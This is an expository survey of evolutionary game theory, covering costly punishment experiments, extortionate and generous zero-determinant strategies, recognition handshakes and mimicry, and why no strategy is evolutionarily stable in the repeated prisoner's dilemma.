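A punisher that stopped punishing a defector after one failed attempt would lose only 1 on each defector that ignored the fine, so it would need only about one defector in eleven to respond. But a defector would do better to ignore the fine. One that ignores it loses 3 once, while one that responds loses 6 in fines over the 20 rounds and another 6 by contributing.

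Wolff allows for both reactions. His reluctant cooperators contribute after a fine. A rare punisher in a group with two of them loses 2 in the first round and gains 3 in every later one, so punishers can invade a population of reluctant cooperators if the probability of another round is above 0.4. In a group with two retaliators, a punisher loses 5 in the first round and never recovers it, so punishers cannot invade a population of retaliators. Since reluctant cooperators and retaliators behave identically while nobody punishes, drift can again replace one with the other.

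The strategies that Rand and colleagues allow may be too simple to settle the matter. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016) explain in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* that reactive strategies depend only on the other player's last move. A reactive player cannot give in when fined for defecting but resist when fined for cooperating, because it does not remember its own moves. People can make this distinction, which would make giving in to punishment less risky.

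### What punishers earn in the laboratory

Fehr and Gächter's *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002) reports the best-known experiment on costly punishment. Participants played public goods games anonymously, in groups whose members changed every round, so punishers could not benefit if the people they fined behaved better afterward. People still paid to punish, and contributions rose in response. But Roberts points out that punishment lowered both individual and group payoffs, and the experiment does not show how such punishment could spread.

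Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don't punish* (2008), tested punishment among players who met repeatedly. They recruited 104 people from colleges in the Boston area, who played in pairs and changed partners after each game. Each round had a 75 per cent chance of being followed by another, and the 1,230 games lasted between one and nine rounds. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the other player 2 units in one version and 3 in another, while defecting took 1 unit from the other player. In half of the sessions, players could also use their turn to punish, which cost them 1 unit and made the other player lose 4.

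| Benefit of cooperating | Option to punish | Moves that were cooperative | Moves that were punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no | 21.2% | – |
| 2 | yes | 52.4% | 7.6% |
| 3 | no | 43.0% | – |
| 3 | yes | 59.7% | 5.8% |

The option to punish raised cooperation but made no significant difference to average payoffs, because the losses from punishment roughly offset the gains from added cooperation (see the table). With a benefit of 2, each cooperative move adds 1 to the pair's total, a defection adds nothing, and a punishment subtracts 5. The average payoff per move was therefore about 0.21 without the option and 0.14 with it. With a benefit of 3, the averages were about 0.86 and 0.90.

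In both versions, the more often people punished, the less they earned, and the five highest earners in the version with a benefit of 2 never punished. How often someone cooperated or defected had no clear relation to their earnings. High earners typically answered a defection by defecting, as tit-for-tat does, and low earners by punishing. Dreber and colleagues checked whether punishers had simply met more defectors, and found that responding to defection with punishment was itself associated with lower earnings. The pattern was the same in the last quarter of the games. They conclude that costly punishment probably evolved for some purpose other than promoting cooperation, such as establishing dominance.

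Roberts dismisses the result as a product of the design, for the same reasons he gives against Rand and colleagues. The data do not fully support him. When the benefit was 2 and nobody could punish, only about a fifth of moves were cooperative, so tit-for-tat had not secured cooperation. The option to punish more than doubled that share. Average payoffs would have risen if people had punished in fewer than about 6 per cent of their moves instead of 7.6, so the design did not make a loss inevitable. However, the players who punished gave up some of their own payoff to bring about a rise in cooperation that also benefited everyone else.

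Punishment can lower a group's earnings in short games but raise them in longer ones. According to Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, earlier experiments in which punishment left players poorer lasted ten rounds at most. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Renner and Sefton compared games of ten and 50 rounds, each played by fixed groups of three. Roberts reports that punishment was profitable with 50 rounds but not with ten. Average contributions rose from 7.2 of 20 tokens without punishment to 16.8 with it, and average income from 23.6 to 26.6.

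Those figures are consistent if each token in the pot returned half a token to every member, as in Roberts's description of the game. The extra contributions then added 4.8 tokens to each player's income per round. Players spent 0.46 of a token on punishing and lost three times as much in fines, for a total of about 1.8, leaving a net gain of 3. People seem to respond to fines more slowly than Roberts's defectors, for whom four rounds were enough.

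Roberts infers that punishing was in the individual's own interest, "at least at the average level". The averages show that groups that could punish earned more than groups that could not, but they don't show whether the members who punished earned more than those who left it to others. A punisher who pays any fee earns less than a group member who contributes as much and never punishes.

Whether selection favours such a punisher depends on whom players copy. In the ten-round example, the punisher ends with 8.3 and the cooperator beside it with 9.3, so punishing declines if players copy only members of their own group. It can spread if they also copy from other groups, because players in groups without a punisher earn 3.3. Roberts's simulation fits the second case, since players reproduce according to how their payoffs compare with those across a whole island of 1,000 groups.

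Other experiments are relevant to his assumptions. In one that he cites, the fee and the fine were each either 1 or 3. Contributions increased only when the fee was 1 and the fine was 3, the one combination for which his condition predicts a profit. A fine of 3 did not increase contributions when the fee was also 3, so people took their own costs into account.

Altruistic punishers who contribute and punish from a single motive also seem to be less common than many models suppose. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* compares people who contribute when others do with people inclined to contribute nothing. Both groups punished people who contributed less than they did, to a similar degree. Once they faced punishment, the free riders also contributed, much as Roberts's responsive defectors do, and then punished others for giving less.

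## Extortionate and generous strategies, and players who switch between them

Generous tit-for-tat responds only to the other player's last move. A player who also remembers its own last move has much more control over a repeated game. By choosing when to withhold help, it can fix an opponent's payoff, claim most of the gains from cooperation, or bear most of any loss. A player with a longer memory can also recognize players that use its own strategy, cooperate with them and be harsh to everyone else.

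### Payoff relations that one player can enforce

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), which apply respectively after a round in which both players cooperated, only the player itself did, only the opponent did, or neither did. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). Win-stay-lose-shift is (1, 0, 0, 1), because it repeats its last move after the two higher payoffs, R and T, and changes it after the two lower ones. Two players who use win-stay-lose-shift return to mutual cooperation two rounds after a mistake.

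Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that some memory-one strategies force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the opponent does. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, give a short proof that uses the four numbers

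(p₁ − 1, p₂ − 1, p₃, p₄).

Each number is the expected change in the player's cooperation from one round to the next. The first two are never positive because they apply after the player has cooperated, when its cooperation can't increase, and the last two are never negative because they apply after it has defected. The number of times a player stops cooperating differs by at most one from the number of times it starts, so in the long run the average of the four numbers, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is zero.

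Now suppose that the player chooses its probabilities so that, in every outcome, the corresponding number equals α times its own payoff plus β times the opponent's payoff plus γ. The average of this expression must also be zero. If X is the player's average payoff and Y the opponent's, this means that

αX + βY + γ = 0.

Press and Dyson call these zero-determinant strategies because their own proof makes a determinant vanish. Not every relation is possible, since probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, and no player can fix its own payoff. Three kinds of strategy matter here:

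- Equalisers fix the opponent's payoff at a chosen value between P and R.
- Extortionate strategies enforce X − P = χ(Y − P) with χ > 1. Compared with mutual defection, the player gains χ times as much as the opponent.
- Generous strategies enforce R − X = χ(R − Y) with χ > 1. Compared with mutual cooperation, the player loses χ times as much as the opponent.

If χ = 1, both players earn the same, as they do when one of them plays tit-for-tat.

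Adami and Hintze study the equaliser (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01) in a game with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Subtracting 1 from the first two probabilities gives −0.01, −0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The opponent's payoffs in the same four outcomes are 3, 5, 0 and 1, so each number equals 0.01 × (2 − the opponent's payoff). These numbers average zero over a long game, so every opponent earns an average of exactly 2 per round.

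The next table gives the average payoffs of this equaliser, of Press and Dyson's example of an extortionate strategy, and of a generous strategy in the same game. The player's own payoff comes first.

| Strategy | Against a cooperator | Against a defector | Against its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equaliser (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01) | 3.67 to 2 | 0.75 to 2 | 2 each |
| Extortionate, χ = 3 (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) | 3.73 to 1.91 | 1 each | 1 each |
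| Generous, χ = 2 (1, 0.65, 0.4, 0.1) | 3 each | 0.78 to 1.89 | 3 each |

Against an extortionate player, an opponent can raise its own payoff only by letting the extortioner gain χ times as much. Press and Dyson therefore expected opponents who simply adapt to end up cooperating fully. In their numerical runs with χ = 5, opponents who improved their strategies in small steps always ended up with a payoff of 1.59, while the extortioner got 3.94. An opponent who understands the situation can instead refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

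### Winning every match and losing the population

Press and Dyson's results describe two fixed players. In a population, a strategy's payoff against its own kind matters as well.

Adami and Hintze's equaliser beats win-stay-lose-shift by 27/11, or about 2.45, to 2. But two win-stay-lose-shift players earn 3 each, while two equalisers hold each other to 2. If w is the share of win-stay-lose-shift players, the average payoffs are

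- for equalisers, 2(1 − w) + 2.45w;
- for win-stay-lose-shift players, 2(1 − w) + 3w.

Win-stay-lose-shift players therefore earn 0.55w more. They lose every match against an equaliser, yet they take over from any starting share.

An equaliser gives every opponent the same payoff, including other equalisers. It therefore spreads if it earns more against the other strategy than that strategy earns against itself. It replaces cooperators, because it earns 3.67 against them while they earn 3 against each other. It loses to defectors, who earn 1 against each other, because it earns only 0.75 against them. Adami and Hintze simulated the contest with win-stay-lose-shift, using 1,024 players who each played against eight random others. On average, the 40 runs went much as the replicator equation predicts.

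Adami and Hintze then let strategies mutate. Each of the 1,024 players carried five genes, one for its first move and one for each of the four probabilities. One per cent of the population died in each update, and each gene of an offspring had a 1 per cent chance of changing to a random value. All players started as equalisers. After 50,000 updates, or about 500 generations, they traced the ancestry of the surviving players and averaged the results over 40 runs.

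The equalisers had evolved into a forgiving strategy close to (0.935, 0.229, 0.266, 0.42), which cooperates 42 per cent of the time after mutual defection. Without mutation, the equaliser would have won, because it earns 2.125 against this strategy, while the strategy earns only 2.11 against itself. Adami and Hintze explain that the mutants of an equaliser are almost never equalisers, since two of the four probabilities must have exact values that depend on the other two. The equaliser's advantage was only 0.015, so the runs don't show that mutation would defeat a strategy with a larger one.

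Extortionate strategies do even worse against themselves. Two extortioners with a factor of 3 each demand three times the other's gain, so neither can gain anything. They stop cooperating for good the first time both defect, because p₄ is zero. Any newcomer who lets an extortioner gain something also gains something, and so earns more than the extortioners earn from each other.

### Extortion in small and large populations

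The size of the population determines whether this weakness matters. Suppose that a single mutant joins N − 1 extortioners, and that the mutant gains u in its matches with them. Each extortioner gains χu from the mutant but nothing from the other extortioners, so its average gain over N − 1 opponents is χu/(N − 1). The mutant earns more than the extortioners if

N − 1 > χ.

With two players, the extortioner always wins. In a population of 100, extortioners can resist mutants only if they take more than 99 times as much as their opponents. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, derived the same limit for small changes in strategy.

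Extortioners rarely last in large populations, but they can help cooperation to start. In a simple game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 3. Defectors earn 0 from each other, and a rare win-stay-lose-shift player can't invade them because it cooperates in every second round and so earns −0.5. An extortioner also ends up defecting against defectors and earns 0, so extortioners can replace them by neutral drift. An extortioner with a factor of 2 earns 0.84 against a win-stay-lose-shift player, who earns 0.42. Win-stay-lose-shift players can invade because 0.42 is more than extortioners earn from each other, and they can then take over because they earn 2 from each other. The population can therefore move from defection to extortion by chance, and from extortion to cooperation by selection.

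Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated a finite population that could remain stuck in defection for a long time when only defectors and win-stay-lose-shift players were available. Adding either extortioners or tit-for-tat players let it escape. Extortion was never the most common strategy.

Removing extortioners can make cooperation less likely. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen allowed only strategies that enforce a linear relation between payoffs, and assumed that mutants differ only slightly from their parents. When they excluded strategies close to extortion, average payoffs fell in every population of more than two players, and a population of 100 almost never became cooperative. This result depends on the assumption of small mutations, under which a population of defectors can reach cooperation only through extortion. Cooperation did not last forever, because unconditional cooperators could drift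 into a population of generous players, after which selfish strategies returned.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund also let mutants use any memory-one strategy. They compared the time the population spent near each kind of strategy with the time expected if all strategies earned the same. Only very small populations spent more time than expected near equalisers, extortioners and zero-determinant strategies as a whole. In larger ones, strategies similar to win-stay-lose-shift soon dominated, and average payoffs rose.

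Extortion can succeed in a large population if extortioners never meet their own kind. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund give the example of hosts and the microbes that live in them. If the microbes evolve faster, they adapt to whatever their host does, and their best response to an extortionate host is to cooperate. The hosts can then evolve extortion and keep most of the gains. The hosts have to evolve slowly because, once the microbes cooperate, a host would do even better by defecting, and the microbes would then no longer benefit from cooperating.

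Extortioners do not always help cooperation when players interact locally. In *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) simulated five strategies, including extortion, on networks. When players copied more successful neighbours, neither extortioners nor unconditional cooperators survived. When players instead chose whichever strategy would give the highest payoff against their current neighbours, all five could coexist, and extortioners again spread by drift among defectors.

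### Opponents who refuse to be extorted

Giving in to an extortioner is the opponent's best response only if the extortioner never changes strategy. A player who refuses gives up some payoff, but the extortioner loses χ times as much under the payoff relation it enforces. Refusal is therefore a form of costly punishment, with a fee-to-fine ratio of 1:χ set by the extortioner's own strategy.

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners earned more than every one of their human opponents, but less than the generous players did, because people punished them by refusing to cooperate fully. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports the opposite. When the game was long enough and participants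 knew they were playing against a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and people eventually cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson's distinction may explain the difference, since refusing to cooperate makes sense only if the opponent might change its behavior.

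Some memory-one strategies make extortion unprofitable without any such understanding. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, call a strategy unbending if demanding more from it lowers an extortioner's payoff. Their example is a strategy that a machine-learning program produced for tournaments, roughly (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). It always cooperates after mutual cooperation. If it defected while the other player cooperated, it defects again, and after mutual defection it cooperates only 12 per cent of the time.

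An extortioner must occasionally defect after mutual cooperation to get its larger share, and it does so more often the larger its factor. Each such defection is likely to start a long period in which both players defect. The effect on average payoffs, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, is:

| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner against a cooperator | Extortioner against the unbending player | Unbending player against the extortioner |
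|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 1.99 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 3.86 | 1.88 | 1.22 |

The extortioner still earns more than its opponent in every match, but it would earn the most by demanding nothing extra. Resisting also lowers the unbending player's own payoff. At a factor of 4, a cooperator who gives in earns 1.71 against the extortioner, 0.49 more than the unbending player does. Cooperators are second-order free riders here as well, because they earn the same as unbending players when there are no extortioners and more in matches with extortioners.

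Chen and colleagues placed cooperators, extortioners and unbending players on a square grid, where each plays with four neighbours and a neighbour's offspring replaces any player who dies. Without unbending players, extortioners with a very large extortion factor could make up half of the population. With unbending players, extortioners did not dominate at any factor. At a factor of 4, unbending players were the most common type, cooperators also held more than a third of the grid, and extortioners held the rest.

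Unbending players had a larger share of the population than cooperators because they were better at replacing extortioners and harder for extortioners to replace. But selection in this model was very weak, which kept all shares fairly close to one third. The model also left out defectors, so it doesn't show whether unbending players can keep a population cooperative when every strategy is possible.

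### How generous a strategy can be

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, showed that moderate generosity is hard to displace, even though a generous player never earns more than its opponent. They call a resident strategy robust if no single mutant has more than the neutral 1/N chance of taking over a population of N players. The result assumes weak selection, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on who copies whom.

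Let E(J, I) again be the payoff to a player using J against an opponent using I. Under weak selection, residents using G are robust against a mutant M if

(N − 2)E(M, M) + (2N − 1)E(M, G) ≤ (N + 1)E(G, M) + 2(N − 2)E(G, G).

The coefficients on each side add up to 3N − 3, so subtracting R from every payoff leaves the comparison unchanged. Generous residents earn R from each other, and mutants can earn at most R from each other. Those two terms then drop out in the worst case for the residents. If the mutant earns R − L against a resident, the resident earns R − χL against the mutant. What remains is

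(2N − 1)L ≥ (N + 1)χL, or χ ≤ (2N − 1)/(N + 1).

Stewart and Plotkin define the factor the other way round, so their condition is a minimum of (N + 1)/(2N − 1). The largest factor allowed is 1.25 in a population of three, 1.73 in a population of ten and 1.97 in a population of 100, and it approaches 2 as the population grows. A generous player may lose up to about twice as much as its opponent because the mutant's payoff against residents counts about twice as much in the comparison as the residents' payoff against the mutant.

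Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen derived a much looser limit of N − 1 for generous players. They considered only mutants that differ slightly from the residents, and such mutants cooperate slightly less with each other. Stewart and Plotkin's condition must hold even against mutants that cooperate fully among themselves.

The strategy (1, 0.75, 0.35, 0.1) has a generosity factor of 2 in the game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3. If a player using it cooperates and the opponent defects, the player still cooperates in the next round 75 per cent of the time. This is lenient, but harsh enough that defecting earns less than cooperating. A constant defector earns 0.86 against the generous player, who earns −0.29. Generous players earn 2 from each other, so a rare defector does much worse than they do.

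Stewart and Plotkin also proved that, in any population of more than two players, a robust generous strategy can replace every zero-determinant strategy that does not fully cooperate with copies of itself. They started 1,000 simulated populations of 100 players with extortionate strategies and allowed only zero-determinant mutants. On average, these populations evolved towards generosity.

When mutants could use any memory-one strategy, the population spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict, except in very small populations. "Near" means within a distance of 0.05 in the space of the four probabilities that define a strategy. That region contains only about a thousandth of all memory-one strategies, so a hundredfold excess amounts to about a tenth of the time. Selection clearly favours generous strategies, but by this measure the population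 still spends most of its time away from them.

The same simulations favoured strategies close to win-stay-lose-shift, although win-stay-lose-shift itself is not robust. Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that can replace it in a finite population.

### Players who recognise their own kind

Extortioners and equalisers could avoid their main weakness by treating their own kind differently. Adami and Hintze suppose that players carry a visible tag. A tagged equaliser cooperates with other tagged equalisers and plays (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01) against everyone else.

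Consider a mixture of tagged equalisers and defectors, where x is the share of equalisers. Two tagged equalisers earn 3 each, a tagged equaliser earns 0.75 against a defector and the defector earns 2, and two defectors earn 1 each. The equalisers do better if

3x + 0.75(1 − x) > 2x + (1 − x),

which simplifies to x > 0.2. They therefore replace the defectors if they start above 20 per cent of the population. Without tags, the defectors would win from any starting share.

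If the defectors can also recognise each other, they cooperate among themselves and earn 3 instead of 1. The condition becomes

3x + 0.75(1 − x) > 2x + 3(1 − x),

or x > 9/13, which is about 69 per cent. Recognition is thus a large advantage only while one side alone has it.

The threshold is high partly because the equaliser still gives a defector 2. A player who defected against all outsiders would hold a defector to 1 and earn 1 itself. It would do better than ordinary defectors whatever its share of the population, and against a second group that recognised only its own members, it would need just over half of the population to do better. Unlike the punishers in earlier sections, however, this player treats outsiders who cooperate as harshly as those who defect, because it responds to who the opponent is and only incidentally to whether the opponent cooperates.

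### Recognition from play alone

Players don't need tags if they can recognise each other by their moves. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015), in *The Art of War*, built a player that does this, which they call an information player. In its first ten rounds with a new opponent, it chooses the moves that reveal most about the opponent's four probabilities. It can calculate what another information player would do in the same position, so it can recognise an opponent that moves differently as an outsider. In tests where 5 per cent of moves were errors, an information player in a population of 100 could identify 97 of the 99 others as outsiders and had a 90 per cent chance of recognising a new player of its own kind.

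After the ten rounds, it cooperates with its own kind and estimates their share of the population, f. It then chooses how to treat outsiders. If I stands for information players and G for the others, the difference between their average payoffs in a large population is

f[E(I, I) − E(G, I)] + (1 − f)[E(I, G) − E(G, G)].

When f is small, the second bracket matters most, so an information player should earn as much as it can from the others. When f is large, the first bracket matters most, so the player should keep the others' payoffs as low as possible.

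When residents play the generous strategy (1, 0.75, 0.35, 0.1), an information player who cooperates with them earns the same as they do, as long as nobody makes mistakes. One who defects against residents earns 0.86 from them, while they earn −0.29, and it earns 2 with its own kind. If information players make up a share f of the population, their advantage over residents is then 2.29f − 1.14(1 − f), which is positive only if f exceeds one third. The best plan is to cooperate with everyone when f is below one third and to defect against residents when it is above.

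An information player could thus spread by drift, without loss, until it was common enough to attack. In a population of 100, this raises its chance of taking over from 1 per cent to at most about 3 per cent. Lee, Harper and Fryer (2014), in the preprint of *The Art of War*, found chances of 1.6 to 2 per cent in simulations that had no errors and gave players labels instead of making them learn. This doesn't contradict Stewart and Plotkin's condition, which assumes weak selection and a mutant whose behaviour doesn't depend on its share of the population.

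Errors give the information player a much larger advantage. The next table shows the chance that a single mutant takes over a population of 100 in the game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, when 5 per cent of moves are errors. A neutral mutant would have a 1 per cent chance.

| Residents | Information player | Most successful other mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators | 58% | Defector, 59% |
| Defectors | 5.5% | Tit-for-tat, 3.7% |
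| Tit-for-tat | 44% | Cooperator, 49% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 2.0% | Defector, 0.05% |
| Generous, χ = 2 | 16% | Cooperator, 21% |
| Extortionate, χ = 2 | 51% | Cooperator, 55% |
| Information players | – | None succeeded |

After an error, generous players take time to resume cooperation, while unconditional cooperators resume it at once. Errors can therefore let unconditional cooperators invade a population of generous players, and defectors can then replace the cooperators.

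The information player also has advantages that may be unrealistic. It can tell every individual apart, it learns when a new player has replaced an old one, and it assumes that all outsiders use the same strategy. In very small populations, ten rounds of learning may reduce its payoff too much. Without errors, it could neither invade generous tit-for-tat nor lose to it.

### Signals that evolved without a designer

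Recognition can also emerge from selection alone. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (2017), Knight, Harper and colleagues tested all pairs of 164 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in populations of two to 14 players. They also used an evolutionary algorithm to produce three new strategies, selecting those that most often took over a population when they started as half of it.

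Two of the three evolved a "handshake", a fixed series of opening moves that lets players of the same kind recognize each other, although nothing in the algorithm required one. One cooperates twice and then defects, and the other cooperates once and then defects twice. With few exceptions, each goes on to cooperate only if the opponent made the same moves.

The strategies with handshakes were the best at resisting newcomers. The most resistant was Collective Strategy, a human-designed strategy that cooperates once, defects once and then cooperates with any opponent that did the same, until that opponent defects. In a population of 14, a single mutant replaced it 0.16 per cent of the time on average, compared with 7 per cent for a neutral mutant. The evolved strategies with handshakes were almost as resistant, at 0.27 and 0.51 per cent.

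The best invaders had no handshake. In a population of 14, the most successful took over the population 21 per cent of the time. These strategies never defect first but retaliate against opponents who do. A handshake requires at least one early defection, which provokes retaliators among the other strategies. This does little harm when most opponents are of the player's own kind, but a lone invader meets only other strategies. Collective Strategy, the most secure resident, ranked only 23rd as an invader. Knight and colleagues suggest that a player who knew the population's make-up could begin without a handshake and adopt one when its own kind became common enough, which resembles the information player's plan.

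They also confirmed that results for two players are a poor guide to larger groups. Defectors were the second-best invaders in a population of two but ranked 101st in a population of 14. One extortionate strategy fell from 16th to 145th, while a generous one rose from 112th to 70th. The experiment was limited to two strategies at a time, without mutation, and the averages depend on which 164 strategies people happened to write. Errors might also disrupt a handshake.

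Longer memory was an advantage throughout, and no memory-one strategy was among the five best in populations of more than three. Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a memory-one opponent, because some memory-one strategy would produce the same payoffs. Their theorem is compatible with this result because it does not cover games between players with long memories, where recognition helps most. *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) also reports that strategies with longer memories promote cooperation more effectively.

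A player can also use its memory to decide when an opponent deserves harsh treatment. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reran a computer tournament that tit-for-tat had won around 1980. One entry, by Otto Borufsen, mostly plays like tit-for-tat but can escape cycles of retaliation. Every 25 turns it checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the opponent seems to play at random or defects too much. Borufsen's entry won 31 per cent of 25,000 reruns, and tit-for-tat won 63 per cent. Unlike a handshake, this rule bases punishment on the opponent's conduct. But strategies in a tournament don't reproduce, so the result doesn't show whether the switching player would spread.

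### Copying the signal

A signal protects its users only as long as others cannot copy it. Suppose everyone carries a tag, cooperates with others who carry it and defects against everyone else, with the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. A defector who acquires the tag earns 5 from each match, while the residents earn 3 from each other. Tagged defectors spread until the tag no longer shows who will cooperate. Adami and Hintze expect the original players to respond by agreeing on a new tag, which others then copy, much as hosts and parasites keep adapting to each other.

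Moves are harder to fake than tags. A defector who copied the handshake of Collective Strategy would exploit its opponent once, and the opponent would then defect for the rest of the match. In a long game, the defector would earn little more than 1 per round while the residents earned almost 3. But Adami and Hintze warn that a subtler mimic could give the right signals and exploit its opponents only slightly. Lee, Harper and Fryer also say that mimics might be able to invade their information players.

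Mimics who give the signal but cooperate with everyone can also make the population vulnerable to defectors. When all players give the signal, these mimics earn the same as the residents, so their share can drift upward. A defector without the signal earns 1 from each resident and 5 from each mimic. If the mimics' share is d, the defector earns 1 + 4d on average, compared with 3 for the rest of the population. Defectors can therefore invade once mimics make up more than half of the population.

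## Why no strategy is stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

The mimics who can drift into a group of signallers are one example of a weakness that every strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has, with or without signals, as long as players make no mistakes. For any resident strategy, there is a mutant that behaves exactly like the residents when it meets them but would respond differently to some third player.

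### How cooperators undermine tit-for-tat

Let R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, and suppose that after each round the game continues with a probability of 0.75. A game then lasts four rounds on average. The average payoffs per round to the player named on the left are:

| | against tit-for-tat | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Cooperator | 3 | 3 | 0 |
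| Defector | 1.75 | 4 | 1 |

A defector exploits tit-for-tat once, earning 4, and then earns 1 in each further round. With three further rounds on average, its expected total is 7, or 1.75 per round. Tit-for-tat players earn 3 per round from each other, so a rare defector cannot invade.

Cooperators, however, earn 3 as well, so their share can drift upward. If it reaches a, a rare defector earns more than the residents when

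1.75(1 − a) + 4a > 3,

which simplifies to a > 5/9. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the same three strategies to illustrate an indirect invasion, and Retaliators and costly punishers are vulnerable in the same way.

A failed invasion by defectors, however, leaves costly punishers less common relative to cooperators but makes tit-for-tat players more common, because they do better against defectors than cooperators do (0.75 compared with 0). Even defectors who spread at first may die out. If cooperators make up 70 per cent of the population when a few defectors appear, defectors rise to about 19 per cent under the replicator equation. Tit-for-tat players increase relative to cooperators throughout, and the defectors then die out, leaving cooperators at about 32 per cent. Defectors take over completely only if cooperators start above five sixths of the population.

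Mutation can protect tit-for-tat. If the population is very large and rare mutations produce the three strategies equally often, a few defectors are always present, and they limit the number of cooperators. The population reaches a balance when cooperators make up exactly one third of it, well below five ninths. With only these three strategies, tit-for-tat is displaced by chance, in populations too small for this balance to last.

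Other mutants can displace tit-for-tat through selection alone. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. When it meets tit-for-tat, the two take turns exploiting each other, and the tit-for-tat player averages 1.71. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, overlooks the first defection and earns 2.25. If mutation keeps supplying suspicious players, tit-for-two-tats spreads among tit-for-tat players. Suspicious tit-for-tat earns 3.25 against tit-for-two-tats, so it can invade once tit-for-two-tats exceeds about 74 per cent of the population. Defectors instead favour tit-for-tat, which loses less to them than tit-for-two-tats does, so the direction of change depends on which mutants arrive most often.

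### From tit-for-tat to all strategies

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning computer tournaments organized by Robert Axelrod, who argued that such reciprocity was evolutionarily stable. His test required only a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than the definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). According to *No Strategy Can Win*, Selten and Hammerstein showed that the repeated prisoner's dilemma has no ESS in a 1984 commentary on gaps in the logic of tit-for-tat.

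The proof is short for pure strategies, which never choose their moves at random. Two players who both use a pure strategy I always produce the same sequence of moves. Pick a history that departs from this sequence, and let J be a strategy that behaves exactly like I except after that history. The history never arises when I and J play each other or themselves, so all four payoffs are equal. An ESS would have to do strictly better than J against either I or J, so I is not an ESS.

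Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that I and J do not always remain equal when other strategies are present, so a tie of this kind may not be harmless. Their argument cast doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, their condition for stability was that a mutant that ties with the residents must not do better than the residents against any third strategy.

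It is easy to construct a third strategy K that breaks the tie. K departs from the usual sequence of moves to bring about the history on which I and J differ. Suppose that I defects at that point and J cooperates. K defects in the same round, then cooperates with anyone who cooperated in that round and defects against anyone who did not. With the payoffs above, J gets 0 once and then 3 in every round, an average of 2.25 from that point, while I averages at most 1. If instead I cooperates and J defects, K rewards the defection. K may do badly itself, but J gains on I as long as mutation keeps supplying K.

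K's reward outweighs J's immediate loss only if the game lasts long enough. *Chaos, cheating and cooperation* (Brembs, 1996) gives the condition that the continuation probability must exceed the smaller of (T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S). Both are one third in this example. The two fractions correspond to two ways of rewarding J, since K can either cooperate or defect in the round where I and J differ.

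Strategies that randomize need a separate argument, because random moves may produce every possible history, leaving no unused history in which a mutant could act differently. Farrell and Ware took an intermediate step in *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), which deals with finite mixtures of pure strategies. Brembs credits Lorberbaum with extending the result in 1994 to strategies that randomize.

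Randomizing does not make a strategy stable. Suppose a resident strategy randomizes between cooperating and defecting after some history. If this strategy is a Nash equilibrium, both moves must be equally good there, so a mutant that always cooperates after this history ties with the residents, and so does one that always defects. Against any third strategy, the resident's payoff is a weighted average of the two mutants' payoffs. If the third strategy treats the two moves differently, one of the mutants must do better against it than the resident does.

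### The way back from defection

The proofs also apply to defectors. Suspicious tit-for-tat is a neutral mutant in a population of defectors because it never cooperates with them, so all players earn 1.

*No Strategy Can Win* pairs it with a second mutant, which it calls cooperate-tit-for-tat. This player cooperates in the first two rounds whatever happens and copies its opponent after that. Against a defector it is exploited twice, and averages 0.56. Against a suspicious player it loses the first round, but the suspicious player copies its cooperation in the second, and the two cooperate from then on. It averages 2.25 from that match. If s is the share of suspicious players, it can invade when

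2.25s + 0.56(1 − s) > 1,

or when s exceeds about 26 per cent.

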